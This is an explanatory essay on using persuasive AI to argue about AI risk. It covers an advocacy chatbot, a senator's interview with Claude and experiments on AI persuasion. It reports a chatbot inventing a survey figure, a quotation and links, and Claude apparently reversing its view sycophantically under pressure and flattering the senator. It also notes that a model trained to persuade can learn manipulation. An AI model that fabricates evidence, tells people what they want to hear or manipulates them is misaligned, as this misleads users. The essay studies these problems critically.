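# Using persuasive AI to argue for concern about AI risk

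## What it means to use AI to argue for concern about AI

Persuasive AI is an AI system that someone has instructed or trained to change what people believe or do. Advertisers, political campaigns and governments have uses for it, and so do some people who worry about AI. A few of these people have built chatbots that argue that advanced AI is dangerous. Others have interviewed a model and published its answers as a warning. These efforts concern AI risk, the possibility that AI systems cause serious harm, from job losses to human extinction. The narrower term existential risk, or x-risk, means a risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects.

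Someone who has concluded that AI is dangerous and that too few people know it must decide whether to use AI to persuade them. An AI system can hold thousands of conversations at once, for little money, and argue well in each. *Import AI 462* (Clark, 2026) describes experiments in which AI out-persuaded elite debaters, by 4.1 percentage points even after the researchers had coached them. This lead disappeared when the researchers made the AI write messages of human length at human speed, so much of the advantage seems to come from how much an AI can write in the time available. A campaign that runs a chatbot has no reason to limit it in this way.

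### How a language model becomes an advocate

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Its developers train it on an enormous amount of text, adjusting billions of internal numbers (its weights) to improve its predictions. They then train it further to follow instructions and hold a conversation. The finished model tends to write in certain tones and refuses some topics, but it can write for or against most positions, depending on the text it receives.

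An advocacy chatbot is a conversational system whose operator has set it up to argue for one position. The operator does this through a system prompt, a set of instructions that the model receives before the user's first message and that the user normally never sees. The prompt might tell the model to explain why some researchers fear human extinction, to ask what the user doubts, and to keep replies short. The operator can also supply context, such as a file of common objections with prepared answers, or articles that a search program looks up for each question. Good context makes the model less likely to hallucinate, which means presenting a false statement or invented source as fact, but does not rule it out. Neither the prompt nor the context changes the model's weights. If the operator deletes the prompt, the same model goes back to being a general assistant, and if a rival reverses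 the instructions, it will usually argue the other side.

To train a model to persuade, developers have it talk with many people, ask them afterwards what they believe, and adjust the weights to make the replies that preceded large changes of opinion more likely. In *Risks from AI persuasion*, Beth Barnes (2021) estimated that $100 million might buy five million hours of conversation at $20 an hour, or 30 million ten-minute chats. She also noted that it is easier to ask people whether an argument persuaded them than to check whether an explanation was correct, which takes an expert in the subject. A model trained on whether people were persuaded will learn whatever moves them, and the developers may not know which tactics it has picked up.

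A prompt is easier to inspect than training, since anyone who has the text can read what the operator asked for. But prompting and training are not sharply distinct. An operator who tries forty prompts and keeps the one that shifts the most opinions has also selected for persuasion, without changing the model's weights.

### Four uses

The most direct use is a chatbot that answers people's doubts in conversation. If a visitor writes that engineers could simply switch a dangerous system off, the chatbot responds to that doubt, then to the next one. Its operator doesn't have to guess what an average reader will object to, as the writer of a leaflet does. But the operator sees a bad answer only after the visitor has read it, if at all.

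A model can also write messages for people to send, such as a letter to a legislator or a text to a sceptical brother. The sender reads the draft, can correct it, and sends it under their own name, which gives some protection against errors. It also means the recipient probably takes the words as the sender's own and gives them the weight of a constituent's or a sister's opinion.

Another approach is to ask a model about the dangers of AI and publish the reply as testimony, as US Senator Bernie Sanders did with his interview of a chatbot. This can be persuasive because an AI that appears to admit that AI is dangerous sounds like an insider. But a model has no inside knowledge of what future systems will do, and its answers vary with the wording of the question, with chance, and with sycophancy, the tendency of a model to agree with the person it is talking to. In an early example, a commenter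 on Barnes's essay asked GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, five times for its opinion of a supposed bill to limit persuasive chatbots. GPT-3 supported the bill twice, opposed it twice and once gave a confused answer, so an interviewer could have quoted it for either side. Later models are far more coherent, but the audience still can't tell from one published answer what other answers the interviewer could have obtained.

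Finally, an organiser can demonstrate a dangerous capability by letting an audience watch a system use it, for example to deceive a tester or break into a computer network. The model's opinions play no part in this. The capability can be persuasion itself. An organiser could have people debate a chatbot, measure their views before and after, and then reveal how far they moved. Researchers collected this kind of evidence under controlled conditions in the experiments Clark describes. A live demonstration is easier to stage, because the organiser picks the task and may show the one success out of fifty attempts. Somebody also has to supply the argument that connects what the system did in the room to the larger harm that the organiser wants people to fear.

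### Informing, persuading and manipulating

A visitor asks an advocacy chatbot what a pause in AI development would involve. If the chatbot only describes the main proposals and the usual objections to them, it has informed her.

Rational persuasion means changing a person's mind by giving reasons and evidence that they can assess. For example, a visitor might tell a chatbot that engineers could always switch off a dangerous AI system. The chatbot replies that a system pursuing almost any goal would have a reason to prevent its own shutdown, because it could not reach the goal once it was off. It adds that researchers dispute how far this applies to real systems. The chatbot's operator hopes the visitor will change his mind, but the visitor can follow the argument, look for flaws and reject it.

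Manipulation is influence that bypasses or exploits a person's reasoning instead of engaging it. Suppose the same visitor mentions that he has a small daughter, and the chatbot then brings up the possibility of her death in every message because frightened parents sign more petitions. The chatbot has given him no new reason to think the danger is real.

Philosophers dispute the exact definition of manipulation, and many cases are less clear than these. One that matters for any advocacy tool is a chatbot that tells only truths but omits every fact that favours the other side. The visitor can assess the reasons he is given but not the facts left out. Instructing a model to argue for one conclusion makes such omissions more likely, even when the operator has forbidden it to lie.

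### Earlier warnings about persuasive AI

Using persuasive AI to argue for concern about AI is awkward for people who worry about the technology, because writers on AI risk had already named persuasive AI as one of the dangers. This is why critics say such a campaign undermines its own warning.

Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work on cryptography and AI safety, imagined a system that would let anyone enter a conclusion, including a moral one, and a target audience, and would return the most convincing arguments for it. At that point, he wrote, people would be unable to take part in any discussion without risking having their values "hijacked". A language model with a system prompt is a rough version of this system, though nobody can guarantee that its arguments are the most convincing available. Dai also listed ways AI could lead to disaster in *The Main Sources of AI Risk?*.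 An entry from October 2020 describes persuasion tools that damage a society's shared ability to work out what is true so badly that humanity stumbles into a catastrophe.

Dai has since become more pessimistic about defences. He suggests in *Wei Dai's Shortform* that protecting people from AI persuasion may require solving metaphilosophy, the question of what makes philosophical reasoning correct, and that this could take several decades. He had earlier argued that a manipulator can easily check whether a person now holds the intended belief, while a system that protects the person has to tell manipulation apart from useful argument, which is much harder to test. A campaigner who wants a chatbot to persuade only by fair means faces the same difficulty.

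Daniel Kokotajlo (2020), in *Persuasion Tools*, quoted Dai's remark at the head of a longer and openly speculative treatment. He described six kinds of tool:

- Analysers use focus groups, data on audiences and trials of rival messages to shape propaganda.
- Feeders are the recommendation and search algorithms that control what people see.
- Chatbots converse with people directly, and a company could retrain them to promote an ideology or a government.
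- Coaches never speak to the target. They study the conversation so far and advise a human on what to say next.
- Drugs might make people more suggestible, perhaps in combination with a chatbot or a coach.
- The "Imperius Curse", which takes its name from a spell in the Harry Potter books, is an input that makes the target agree to a request or adopt a belief. Kokotajlo presumed that it would fail on humans but might work on AI systems.

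An advocacy chatbot is on this list, and a campaign that tests its chatbot's wording on sample audiences is using an analyser as well.

Kokotajlo thought that persuasion tools would improve gradually, that defences would improve too, and that collective reasoning would deteriorate overall, but not massively. He gave a 5% chance that this problem mattered more than AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. Even a modest deterioration troubled him, because a society that reasons less well is worse at noticing and solving problems with AI. He thought it would be almost as bad if this happened only in his own community or in the communities it was trying to influence, which would include the public that an AI-risk chatbot addresses.

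Kokotajlo also considered the hopeful possibility that if every side of a debate had powerful software for making arguments, the side that was right might win more often. He thought this possible but improbable, since some two decades of widespread internet use, big data and AI did not seem to have had that effect. He allowed that people might bring it about in some domains by setting the rules of debate. His doubt rests on an impression of recent history, for which he offered no measurements. The internet also changed a good deal besides the supply of arguments, so the comparison is weak evidence of what a particular chatbot would do.

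Barnes, who went on to found the AI evaluation organisation METR, wrote her essay a year later and drew heavily on the ideas of Carl Shulman, another writer on AI risk. She guessed that the threat from persuasion, as a separate problem, was "maybe 10x smaller" than the threat from standard alignment failure, in which AI systems pursue goals that nobody intended. But she thought it might be just as reasonable to say that a quarter of the scenarios resembling alignment failure would have a significant element of society-wide persuasion.

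She also called her forecasts "very made-up". She gave a 15% chance that "highly competent" persuasion would become possible at least a year before AI could plan strategically over long periods. She counted persuasion as highly competent if a person who talked to an AI for as long as he liked, knowing that it might lie to him, would have about an even chance of trusting it above his other sources for the next few days. She guessed that persuading most people depends more on standard tactics, rhetorical flourish and pretending to belong to their group than on careful argument. The experiments that Clark describes suggest otherwise. When the researchers slowed the AI down, people's ratings fell most for the strength of its arguments and how much they felt they had learned, though people can also feel informed by false claims.

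Barnes advised AI companies to prohibit customers from using their models for "any kind of persuasion or manipulation", and to favour products that help people understand the world. She made no exception for good causes, and one of her pessimistic scenarios shows how they can go wrong. Technology companies under pressure over fake news build automated replies to misleading posts, and adjust the replies according to how well they work. The companies end up doing something very close to optimising for persuasion, with experts and authorities supplying the target beliefs. A campaign would be doing much the same if it chose its conclusion in advance and improved its chatbot according to how many people it persuaded.

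### Disagreement about the risk itself

Experts disagree about how large AI risk is. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that current training methods give an AI a jumble of strange drives that happen to earn high scores in training, and that in much more powerful systems such drives would lead to catastrophe. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, an essay on this argument, takes it seriously but finds it less worrying than Yudkowsky and Soares do, especially for systems of intermediate capability. Other researchers consider extinction far-fetched, or are more concerned with immediate harms. Many of these people know one another's arguments well, so more information alone would probably not resolve their disagreement.

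Human advocates hear objections, and occasionally one of them gives up the cause. A chatbot with a fixed prompt will keep arguing for its side however good a visitor's objection is, unless the operator reads the conversations and takes the objection seriously. A single prompt can also repeat the same error to everyone, whereas volunteers would each be wrong in slightly different ways. A commenter on Kokotajlo's essay bet that everyone who used persuasion tools to strengthen their own convictions would come to believe something false, since even the great philosophers were wrong about some things.

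The operator also has to decide what the chatbot should say when a visitor asks how likely extinction is. Researchers disagree about this, so if the prompt has the chatbot say "likely", thousands of visitors will get a disputed view as if it were settled. To present the disagreement accurately, the operator can instead have the chatbot give the range of expert views and the main reason for each.

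## What campaigners and politicians have tried

In October 2025 Mikhail Samin, who runs a small American non-profit called the AI Safety and Governance Fund, announced a chatbot for people who doubt that AI is likely to kill everyone. He had been making the case in person, to Uber drivers and parliamentary staff among others. People's questions usually showed him which piece of the argument they lacked, and he would supply it. He wanted software that could do the same with strangers. In the title of his announcement, *We’ve automated x-risk-pilling people* (2025), "pilling" is internet slang for converting people to a belief.

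### Samin's chatbot

The chatbot receives about 290,000 tokens of context about AI safety before it answers anyone. That is something like 200,000 words, more than most books contain. Samin tried to convey in it the underlying reasons he considers the problem hard, so that the model could answer objections for which it had no prepared reply.

Samin judged about a third of the replies "basically perfect". He did not explain how he graded them or what was wrong with the rest, which may have been long-winded or contained false statements. Outsiders can't find out by reading the prompt, because he shares it only with a few organisations he trusts. He worries that someone could edit it to argue for things that are untrue.

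Visitors enter their age and profession before the chatbot replies. Samin said this lets the chatbot explain the danger in terms that suit a nurse or a programmer, and lets the fund learn which arguments work on which kinds of people. He eventually wants to know what would make a good Super Bowl commercial, and he thinks many small trials on narrow groups will teach him more than one average over everybody. He accepted that some people dislike the questions. One visitor who otherwise admired the chatbot said they were reluctant to give personal details just to get started.

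The fund finds visitors by advertising on Reddit, a discussion site where people can vote an advertisement down and, if the advertiser allows it, comment underneath. Samin likes this because people complain publicly when a message fails. AIGSI and AISGF's *Preventing AI from killing everyone*, a fundraising page that the fund shares with a partner organisation, puts the cost of a click at ten cents to under fifty cents, so $1,000 buys between 2,000 and 10,000 visits. About 5% of the people who see the fund's long advertisements click on them, compared with a Reddit benchmark of 0.2% to 0.6%, and three quarters of the votes are favourable.

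The ten-cent figure comes from advertisements that the fund ran before it had a chatbot. Those advertisements linked to a written explanation of the risk. Samin said in 2025 that he had not yet done much to tune the advertising for the chatbot, though it still brought in visitors cheaply. A click is also weak evidence of belief, since people click on things that alarm or annoy them. While raising money for the earlier advertisements, Samin acknowledged that his team did not know how much readers changed their minds in the long run.

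### What 24 ratings can show

After a reply, the site asks the visitor how helpful it was, on a scale from "Not at all" to "Completely changed my mind". When Samin announced the chatbot, he had 24 ratings, with a median of 5 and a mean of 4.46 on a scale of 0 to 10.

The AI Safety and Governance Fund prints both numbers on its front page, *AI could end humanity*, under the words "This approach works", but leaves out the number of ratings. It says that users on average "moved nearly halfway" towards having their minds completely changed. On the fundraising page, AIGSI and AISGF repeat this interpretation and add, "People are convinced."

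The scale can't support that, because it starts as a measure of helpfulness and ends as a measure of changed opinion. A visitor who finds a reply clear and useful but still thinks the danger is remote could reasonably give it a 7 for the explanation or a 0 for the effect on her views. Visitors who already agreed with the fund had the same difficulty, and one gave a 0 with a comment explaining why. Some AI safety researchers gave favourable ratings, which Samin found suspicious, since the chatbot had presumably not changed their minds. The confusion can therefore push the average in either direction.

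Even if every visitor had understood the scale as a measure of changed opinion, a mean of 4.46 would not show that people typically moved halfway. Suppose twelve ratings were 8, one was 2, nine were 1 and two were 0. The median would be 5 and the mean 4.46, as the fund reports, but no rating would be near the middle. The chatbot would then have strongly affected half of the raters and barely affected the rest, and it would be useful to find out who was in each group. The site also asks for a rating after a single reply, so one talkative visitor could account for several of the 24 ratings.

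The raters also chose to take part, so they may differ from visitors who left no rating. Someone who reads to the end and enjoys it is more likely to leave a rating than someone who closes the page in irritation after two sentences. We could learn a fair amount about the whole group from 24 ratings if they came from 50 visitors, but very little if they came from 2,000. Neither the announcement nor the front page gives the number of visitors. Samin named selection as his main concern about the data.

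He also separated the ratings from people who had arrived through advertisements. Their median matched the overall one, but their mean was noticeably higher. The overall mean fell after he posted the announcement on a forum where many readers already shared his views. Separating the groups was sensible, because people who already agree cannot be persuaded much further. AIGSI and AISGF call the advertising group "more representative", which it surely is compared with forum readers. But some 95% of the people who saw the advertisement, which was about AI killing everyone, did not click on it. The group includes only people who clicked, started a conversation and agreed to rate it.

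The fund also did not ask visitors for their opinion beforehand and has no control group, so it can't tell how the same people would have rated a good magazine article on the subject or a polite chatbot that explained little. People are not very reliable judges of how much their views have just changed, and some give a generous score out of courtesy. One commenter suggested asking visitors, both before and after the conversation, an open question about which events could cause human extinction, and Samin welcomed the idea. Another pointed out that a visitor who gives a 10 may still not act differently. Samin agreed, but said that the wording at the top of the scale and the written comments made him optimistic that some people do change their minds.

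He is probably right about that. With a median of 5, at least half of the ratings were 5 or higher, so some visitors got something out of the conversation. This is a reasonable basis for continuing work on a prototype. But a donor can't tell from the ratings how many people a larger budget would convince, or whether it would convince anyone who wasn't already leaning that way.

### The dispute over invented evidence

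Within twelve hours of Samin's post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people trying to do the most good with their money and time, a user called titotal checked a paper the chatbot had cited. The paper was real, but it contained neither the 69% figure nor the quotation that the chatbot had attributed to it. "You have basically created a lying propaganda bot," titotal wrote. Every link in the published extract of the conversation was also dead.

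Samin admitted that the chatbot invents links and said that a notice at the bottom of the page warns visitors of this. He said that visitors very rarely asked about surveys of scientists, and that the chatbot was good at discussing the arguments, which was what most of them wanted. He then looked up titotal's conversations with the chatbot and quoted from them, including one in which titotal had asked what percentage of machine-learning experts put the chance of doom above 50%. The chatbot had answered that no representative survey showed a majority doing so, and that most surveys found considerably lower estimates. Samin argued that propaganda consists of misleading statements that benefit one's own side, and that here the chatbot had offered facts that hurt his. A user called astaroth replied some weeks later that propaganda is communication meant to influence opinion, whether true or not,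 and that titotal had never accused anyone of programming the chatbot to fabricate numbers.

"Lying" suggests an intention that nobody has shown. But Samin's claim that the inventions don't favour his side needs more support than a few exchanges with one critic. Somebody would have to collect many of the chatbot's false statements and count how many favour each side. A model that has just been given 200,000 words about the danger could easily invent figures that fit them, even if nobody intended it to.

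The rarity of survey questions is also less reassuring than it sounds, because a visitor who can't judge a technical argument has good reason to ask what the experts think. titotal asked why anyone should trust the chatbot over the 95% of experts who did not consider doom likely. The chatbot replied that this figure was misleading because most of those experts had not studied the core arguments, and that the visitor should look at the arguments. Most of those experts may not have studied them, but that is a factual claim, and the chatbot gave no source for it in the passage that Samin quoted. The notice at the bottom of the page leaves visitors to check claims themselves, and few will open the paper as titotal did.

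### Visitors who felt pushed

Other complaints concerned the chatbot's manner. One reader said that the site was so plainly meant to convince him that it put him on his guard. He recommended motivational interviewing, in which a counsellor first asks people about their own views and reasons, and questions these only later. Samin thought it would be misleading to tell visitors that the site cared about their opinion, and preferred to tell them that they lacked some information that mattered to them.

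Another visitor agreed with the fund about what to do and almost agreed about the danger. The visitor told the chatbot that building superhuman AI was like playing Russian roulette with five of the six chambers loaded, so it was still a very stupid idea and humanity should stop. The chatbot kept arguing that all six were loaded. A human campaigner would probably have accepted the visitor as an ally and moved on. The chatbot instead spent the conversation arguing about how certain disaster is, the point on which researchers disagree most, with someone it had no practical need to persuade.

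Several people also found the replies too long. One person clicked a ready-made question and received answers to three, because the site had added two more without notice. Samin attributed this to a flaw in the site's design, and said he had not yet found a way to shorten the model's replies without making its arguments invalid.

Some of this may be hard to fix with present models. A member of the team behind AISafety.info, a website that answers questions about AI risk, tried Samin's chatbot and commented on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI, that it explained things well but did little to explore what the visitor meant. The team had run into the same problem with its own chatbot. A model told to be curious about the visitor tends to slide into agreeing with everything, while one steered away from agreement sticks to whatever view is already in its context. Samin reported that his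 chatbot also became sycophantic at times in long conversations, though he thought it mostly kept to its position.

### A chatbot that cites its sources

AISafety.info's chatbot, Stampy, has an older and more cautious design. The idea of automating answers to common objections was already circulating in April 2023, when the slides *Alignment Chatbot* (2023) quoted a $5,000 bounty for a conversational agent that would take people quickly through the standard bad arguments about AI alignment. But the slides listed accuracy as the first design aim and citing sources as the second, so that readers could study further and check the facts.

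AISafety.info's *How does the Stampy chatbot work?* explains how the chatbot answers visitors' questions. If a person has already written an answer to the question, Stampy shows that answer. If not, a search program finds relevant passages in a collection of texts on AI safety and passes them to a language model, which writes a summary. The site displays the summary with links to the texts. Engineers call this method retrieval-augmented generation. *AI Safety Chatbot*, the post that announced the tool, describes the collection as a curated set of books, research papers and blog posts about alignment, with new articles added regularly from selected sources.

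Stampy links to documents that its search program has retrieved, unlike Samin's chatbot, which generated the links that titotal found by predicting plausible text. Web addresses produced that way often don't work. Stampy's summary can still misrepresent a document, and AISafety.info warns that Stampy will sometimes make things up, but a visitor who suspects an error can check the source.

Samin's team shared the details of its setup with AISafety.info, but he thought it didn't suit their needs well. He said they wanted a tool that could link to sources, whereas he wanted one that was persuasive and could argue validly against many different views. In his experience, Stampy was good at returning answers people had written but struggled with unusual questions. The AISafety.info team member thought Stampy had got better at those, but admitted that its answers were too dense for the average person.

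Keeping a chatbot to cited sources involves a trade-off between persuasiveness and accuracy. Suppose a visitor who works in insurance says that no company would deploy a system it could not insure. If no article in the collection discusses this, a chatbot that keeps to its sources will give a partly relevant answer about regulation or corporate incentives. A chatbot free to reason from general principles can address the visitor's example directly, which is more likely to hold his attention. It is also more likely to say something false about the insurance industry, and he will have no source to check it against. Neither Samin nor the AISafety.info team offered a measurement of how much the citations reduce persuasiveness, and the trade-off may be smaller than Samin supposes, since a sceptical reader may well trust an answer more if it includes a working link.

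A chatbot that links to its sources can still be one-sided, however. Stampy draws on literature about AI safety, much of it by people who take the danger seriously, and it can cite every sentence correctly while leaving out the critics. To avoid this, an operator would have to add critics' writing to the collection and check that the search program retrieves it.

### Two demonstrations in Congress

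Politicians have also used AI to argue about AI, at first to produce their own statements. In January 2023, Representative Ted Lieu of California introduced a resolution urging the House to focus on AI. OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT, had written the text from a short prompt. That May, Senator Richard Blumenthal of Connecticut opened a hearing on AI with a recording that sounded like him. Software had cloned his voice from his speeches, and ChatGPT had written the words. He immediately told the audience this and asked them to consider what would have happened if the recording had endorsed Ukraine's surrender.

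Both men were showing what ChatGPT could do, so it didn't matter whether it held any views about regulation. Blumenthal's listeners didn't have to trust the software either, because he was arguing that they shouldn't trust it.

### Senator Sanders interviews Claude

On 19 March 2026, Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont, published a nine-minute video in which he questions Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, about privacy and politics. He sits at one end of a long, glossy conference table, facing a smartphone on a microphone stand where a person would normally be (Carvão, 2026). El Sol de México's *Bernie Sanders usa la IA para denunciar a la propia IA* also describes the video's dark lighting and solemn music. A post promoting the video on Sanders's X account called the chatbot's answers "shocking" and a reason for the public to wake up, according to The Daily Dot's *Bernie Sanders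 gets Claude to repeat concerns on AI, privacy*.

Sanders and Claude discussed harms more immediate than human extinction. Sanders asked how much of the information that AI collects is used, and what would surprise Americans about it. Claude replied that companies collect people's browsing history, location, purchases and even how long they pause on a web page, and feed this data into systems that build detailed profiles. When Sanders asked about the purpose, Claude answered, "Money, Senator." It added that campaigns could use such profiles to find voters who were anxious about money or distrustful of institutions, and send each of them a message that exploited that anxiety or distrust. IBTimes UK noted that Sanders had been making similar arguments since late 2025.

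Sanders then asked about a moratorium on new data centres, the large buildings that house the computers AI systems run on. Claude called it a hard question with real trade-offs. It said a moratorium would buy time, but strict rules on collecting and using data might be a stronger approach. Sanders objected that such rules were not going to happen soon, because AI companies were spending hundreds of millions of dollars on politics to prevent them. He asked whether a moratorium made sense given that. "You're absolutely right, Senator," Claude answered. "I was being naive about the political reality." It then called a moratorium a pragmatic response.

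Six days later Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill for a federal moratorium on new AI data centres, to last until national safeguards were in place. El Sol de México treats the video as a way of drawing attention to that proposal. The video had more than two million views, according to Techdirt's *Bernie Sanders “Interviewed” A Chatbot To Expose AI’s Secrets*, but that figure does not show whether it won the moratorium any new supporters.

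### Was Claude persuaded or only agreeable?

Mike Masnick's article in Techdirt is the most detailed criticism. He argues that a chatbot is neither a whistleblower nor a witness, and that Claude's reversal was plain sycophancy, since Sanders disliked the first answer and pushed until he got the one he wanted. He also objects that Claude's early answers describe data brokers and advertising companies, but a viewer would take them as a description of AI companies in general, and Anthropic earns its money from subscriptions and from businesses that pay to use its models. He thinks a law based on this confusion would miss all of its targets. Conservative critics made similar criticisms. RedState's *‘Old Man Yells at Claude’* (2026) called Claude's answer about money "just a little too perfect".

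But Sanders had given Claude a reason, and a person who changes her mind for a good reason is not being sycophantic. His reason had some basis in fact. IBTimes UK reports that the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, announced $100 million in August 2025 for a political committee opposed to strict AI regulation, and that Meta put tens of millions more into another.

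But a moratorium would also have to get through Congress, against the same companies and the same money. If lobbying makes privacy rules unrealistic, it presumably makes a ban on building data centres at least as unrealistic. An adviser who was thinking about the question would have raised this, but Claude simply agreed. That makes the reversal look less like the result of careful thought, though it doesn't prove sycophancy, since people overlook such problems too.

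Mike Bailey, whose AI assistant is itself a version of Claude, tried to reproduce the exchange. 

In *I was being naive* (2026), Bailey and his assistant first sent Sanders's questions to Claude word for word for fresh answers, and it again ended up supporting a moratorium. They then gave it the transcript of the video up to the senator's objection and had it continue from there, three times each with the models Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. All six replies moved towards a moratorium, and none contained the word "naive".

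So other people can reproduce the change of position. Bailey and his assistant also conclude that someone had shaped the dramatic wording, but six runs are too few to show that. Sanders's phone may have been running a different version of the model, and the phrasing varies by chance alone. Masnick noted that viewers do not know what, if anything, the senator's staff had told Claude before filming. The replay also doesn't settle the dispute about sycophancy, because every run contained the same objection from the same side. The results would have been the same whether the lobbying argument convinced the model or the model gives way to any objection.

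### Asking from the other side

Telling these apart requires putting the question to Claude from the opposite side, which several people have begun to do. Will Manidis, the founder of an AI company, posted answers, later reported by Gizmodo, in which Claude told Sanders that companies collect data on a huge scale but told a user who claimed to be President Trump that the practice was mostly harmless. In a blog post, *Sen. Sanders Talks to Claude About AI and Privacy* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier remarked that Claude was "actually pretty good on the issues". A reader replied that Claude had known it was talking to Sanders, and wondered what it would have told someone equally prominent on the right. Another reader had challenged Claude while posing as the conservative writer William F. Buckley, and called the results illuminating but did not share them.

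Masnick ran his own interview with Claude, telling it that he was writing an article to show how silly the exercise was. Claude agreed that Sanders had asked leading questions and that the Claude in the video had given in. Techdirt published the whole conversation with a warning to trust it no more than the senator's. The conversation illustrates Masnick's point well, but it is a weak experiment because he changed both the questions and the stated purpose, and either change could have produced the different answers.

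A better test would change one thing at a time. The tester could open every conversation with Sanders's exact question about a moratorium, and say it comes from Sanders in half of them and from a senator who favours data centres in the other half. If Claude's first answer depends on who is asking, a viewer should not take it as a judgement about data centres.

The tester would then vary the senator's objection. In some conversations the senator would raise the lobbying argument, as Sanders did. In others he would argue the opposite, that Congress should leave the industry alone because strict privacy rules would only help the largest companies, which can afford the lawyers. In a third set he would say that he disagreed and give no reason. If Claude calls itself naive in all three, it is giving way to pressure. If it changes its position only in response to the lobbying argument, and does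 so for either senator, then the argument is probably what persuades it. The tester would need to repeat each version many times and publish every answer, whereas Manidis showed a single pair.

If Claude's answer passed this test, it would be consistent but could be wrong. Viewers would still have to judge the reasons Claude gave for a moratorium, which they could do just as well if Sanders had stated them himself.

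Some commentators defended the video on other grounds. Gizmodo conceded that Claude had revealed no secrets, but thought it useful to have its answers on record for when Congress questions Anthropic's chief executive. He could reasonably reply that a chatbot's output is not a statement by the company. The New Republic's *Bernie Sanders’s New, Necessary, Bold Act* described the video as an attempt to dramatise a new technology by having it explain its own powers. That is a fair description of good political theatre, and the video does teach viewers about real practices in the data trade. The problem is the promotion, which told viewers to be shocked because an AI had described them.

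Some viewers seem to respond to a chatbot as if it were a person. Peter Sinclair, a videographer who campaigns about climate change, shared a video of Sanders questioning Claude in November 2026. Sinclair (2026), in *Bernie Sanders Quizzes Claude on AI, Privacy, and Security*, admitted that he had never asked his own chatbot such probing questions, perhaps because he felt they would embarrass it and he didn't want it to get angry.

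### Human messengers

Other campaigners have spent their money on human creators. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in April that some people in AI safety were trying to reach a mass audience through sponsored posts and partnerships with well-known video makers such as Hank Green. One eight-week programme supported experienced creators, including former climate activists and someone who had made videos about books. During the programme, 60% of what they published had to deal with AI's effects on society, from automation at work to the risk of catastrophe. These creators speak to followers who already know them, and they can refuse a script they think is wrong.

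Sanders, too, relied on human witnesses when he took his case to the Senate floor on 2 December 2026. He called AI a national emergency and asked for a pause on advanced systems and a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. According to Hindustan Times' *Bernie Sanders calls AI a 'national emergency'*, he told his colleagues not to take his own opinion, because he was no expert, and quoted researchers instead. One was Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who puts the chance that AI will drive humanity extinct within a few decades at 10% to 20%. Other experts dispute that estimate, but Hinton gives every senator the same number, and Congress can call him in to explain how he arrived at it.

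## How much talking to an AI changes minds and behaviour

Samin could not tell from 24 ratings how far his chatbot had moved anyone, because he had no one to compare the raters with. Researchers who study political persuasion solve this problem by assigning people at random. They give some people a conversation that tries to persuade them, give a control group no such conversation, and compare the two groups' opinions afterwards. Because the assignment is random, a clear difference between large groups is very probably due to the persuasive conversation. Several teams have run experiments like this with thousands of people, but nearly all the experiments were about ordinary politics or charity.

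### The largest experiments

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments with a total of 76,977 British adults, recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each participant rated a political statement from 0 (no agreement) to 100, discussed it in writing with one of 19 language models, then rated it again. The models were instructed to persuade participants of one of 707 positions, balanced between left and right, on subjects such as health care, housing and immigration. Participants could leave after two exchanges and still be paid, but the average conversation lasted seven exchanges and nine minutes.

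Averaged over everything the researchers tried, the models shifted opinion by 9.4 points compared with the control group. Among people who had initially disagreed with the statement, the shift was 15.2 points.

Other accounts of this work give a different number of participants. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, describes a study by the UK's AI Security Institute in which more than 42,000 people talked to 19 models, and conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than static messages. The models and percentages are those of Hackenburg and colleagues, several of whom work at the institute, so these accounts count as one study. The figure of 76,977 is the sum of three samples, so anyone who took part in two of them would be counted twice.

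### Conversation against a written message

Hackenburg and colleagues compared chatbot conversations with an alternative a campaign could publish, a 200-word persuasive message written by the same model. Talking to OpenAI's GPT-4o shifted opinion by 2.9 points (41%) more than reading its message did. For the larger GPT-4.5, the difference was 3.6 points (52%).

These percentages imply that the message alone shifted opinion by about seven points and the conversation by about ten, so the message achieved roughly two thirds of the effect in perhaps a minute of reading. If both groups respond as the paid participants did, the message will shift more opinion in total when a campaign can find more than about three readers for every two people willing to chat for nine minutes.

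When the researchers surveyed people again a month after the conversations with GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the immediate shift remained. A ten-point shift would have shrunk to about four points.

### What made the chatbots persuasive

Many people fear that AI will persuade by tailoring its arguments to what it knows about each person. The researchers tried three ways of doing this. They gave the model a participant's first rating and the reasons for it, trained models on conversations labelled with details such as age, gender and party, and used such details to choose between possible replies. Personalisation added 0.43 points on average, and no method added as much as one point.

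Asking visitors for their age and profession probably makes the chatbot less than a point more persuasive, though the answers may still be useful for Samin's research.

Facts mattered much more. Hackenburg and colleagues gave the models one of eight sets of instructions, most of them based on theories of persuasion. The most successful set told the model to supply plenty of facts and evidence. It shifted opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the model was simply told to be as persuasive as possible. Two approaches did worse than that simple instruction: moral reframing, which puts a case in terms of the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, in which a campaigner draws people out about their experiences without judging them. Deep canvassing somewhat resembles the motivational interviewing that one of Samin's readers recommended, so this result counts a little against his advice.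 But the reader was worried about visitors who feel pushed and leave, whereas people in a paid study have a reason to stay.

The researchers also counted the checkable claims in each conversation. Each additional claim was associated with another 0.3 points of attitude shift, and differences in the number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation between the versions they tested. This correlation can't prove that the claims caused the shift. A separate study of voters, described in AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026), provides stronger evidence. The model in that study became far less persuasive when the researchers prevented it from using facts.

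Model size also made a modest difference. The results suggest that training with ten times as much computing power would add about 1.6 points. Two versions of GPT-4o of the same size, released seven months apart, differed by 3.5 points because OpenAI had trained the later one differently after its basic training.

Outsiders can also get such gains. The researchers took a version of Llama, Meta's freely available model, that is small enough to run on a laptop. They had it draft at least 12 replies at each turn, and a second model, trained on 56,283 earlier conversations, picked the one it predicted would be most persuasive. This raised the small model's effect from about six points to nine, level with the earlier GPT-4o. A non-profit or its opponents could therefore build a persuasive chatbot without the most expensive models.

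### The cost in accuracy

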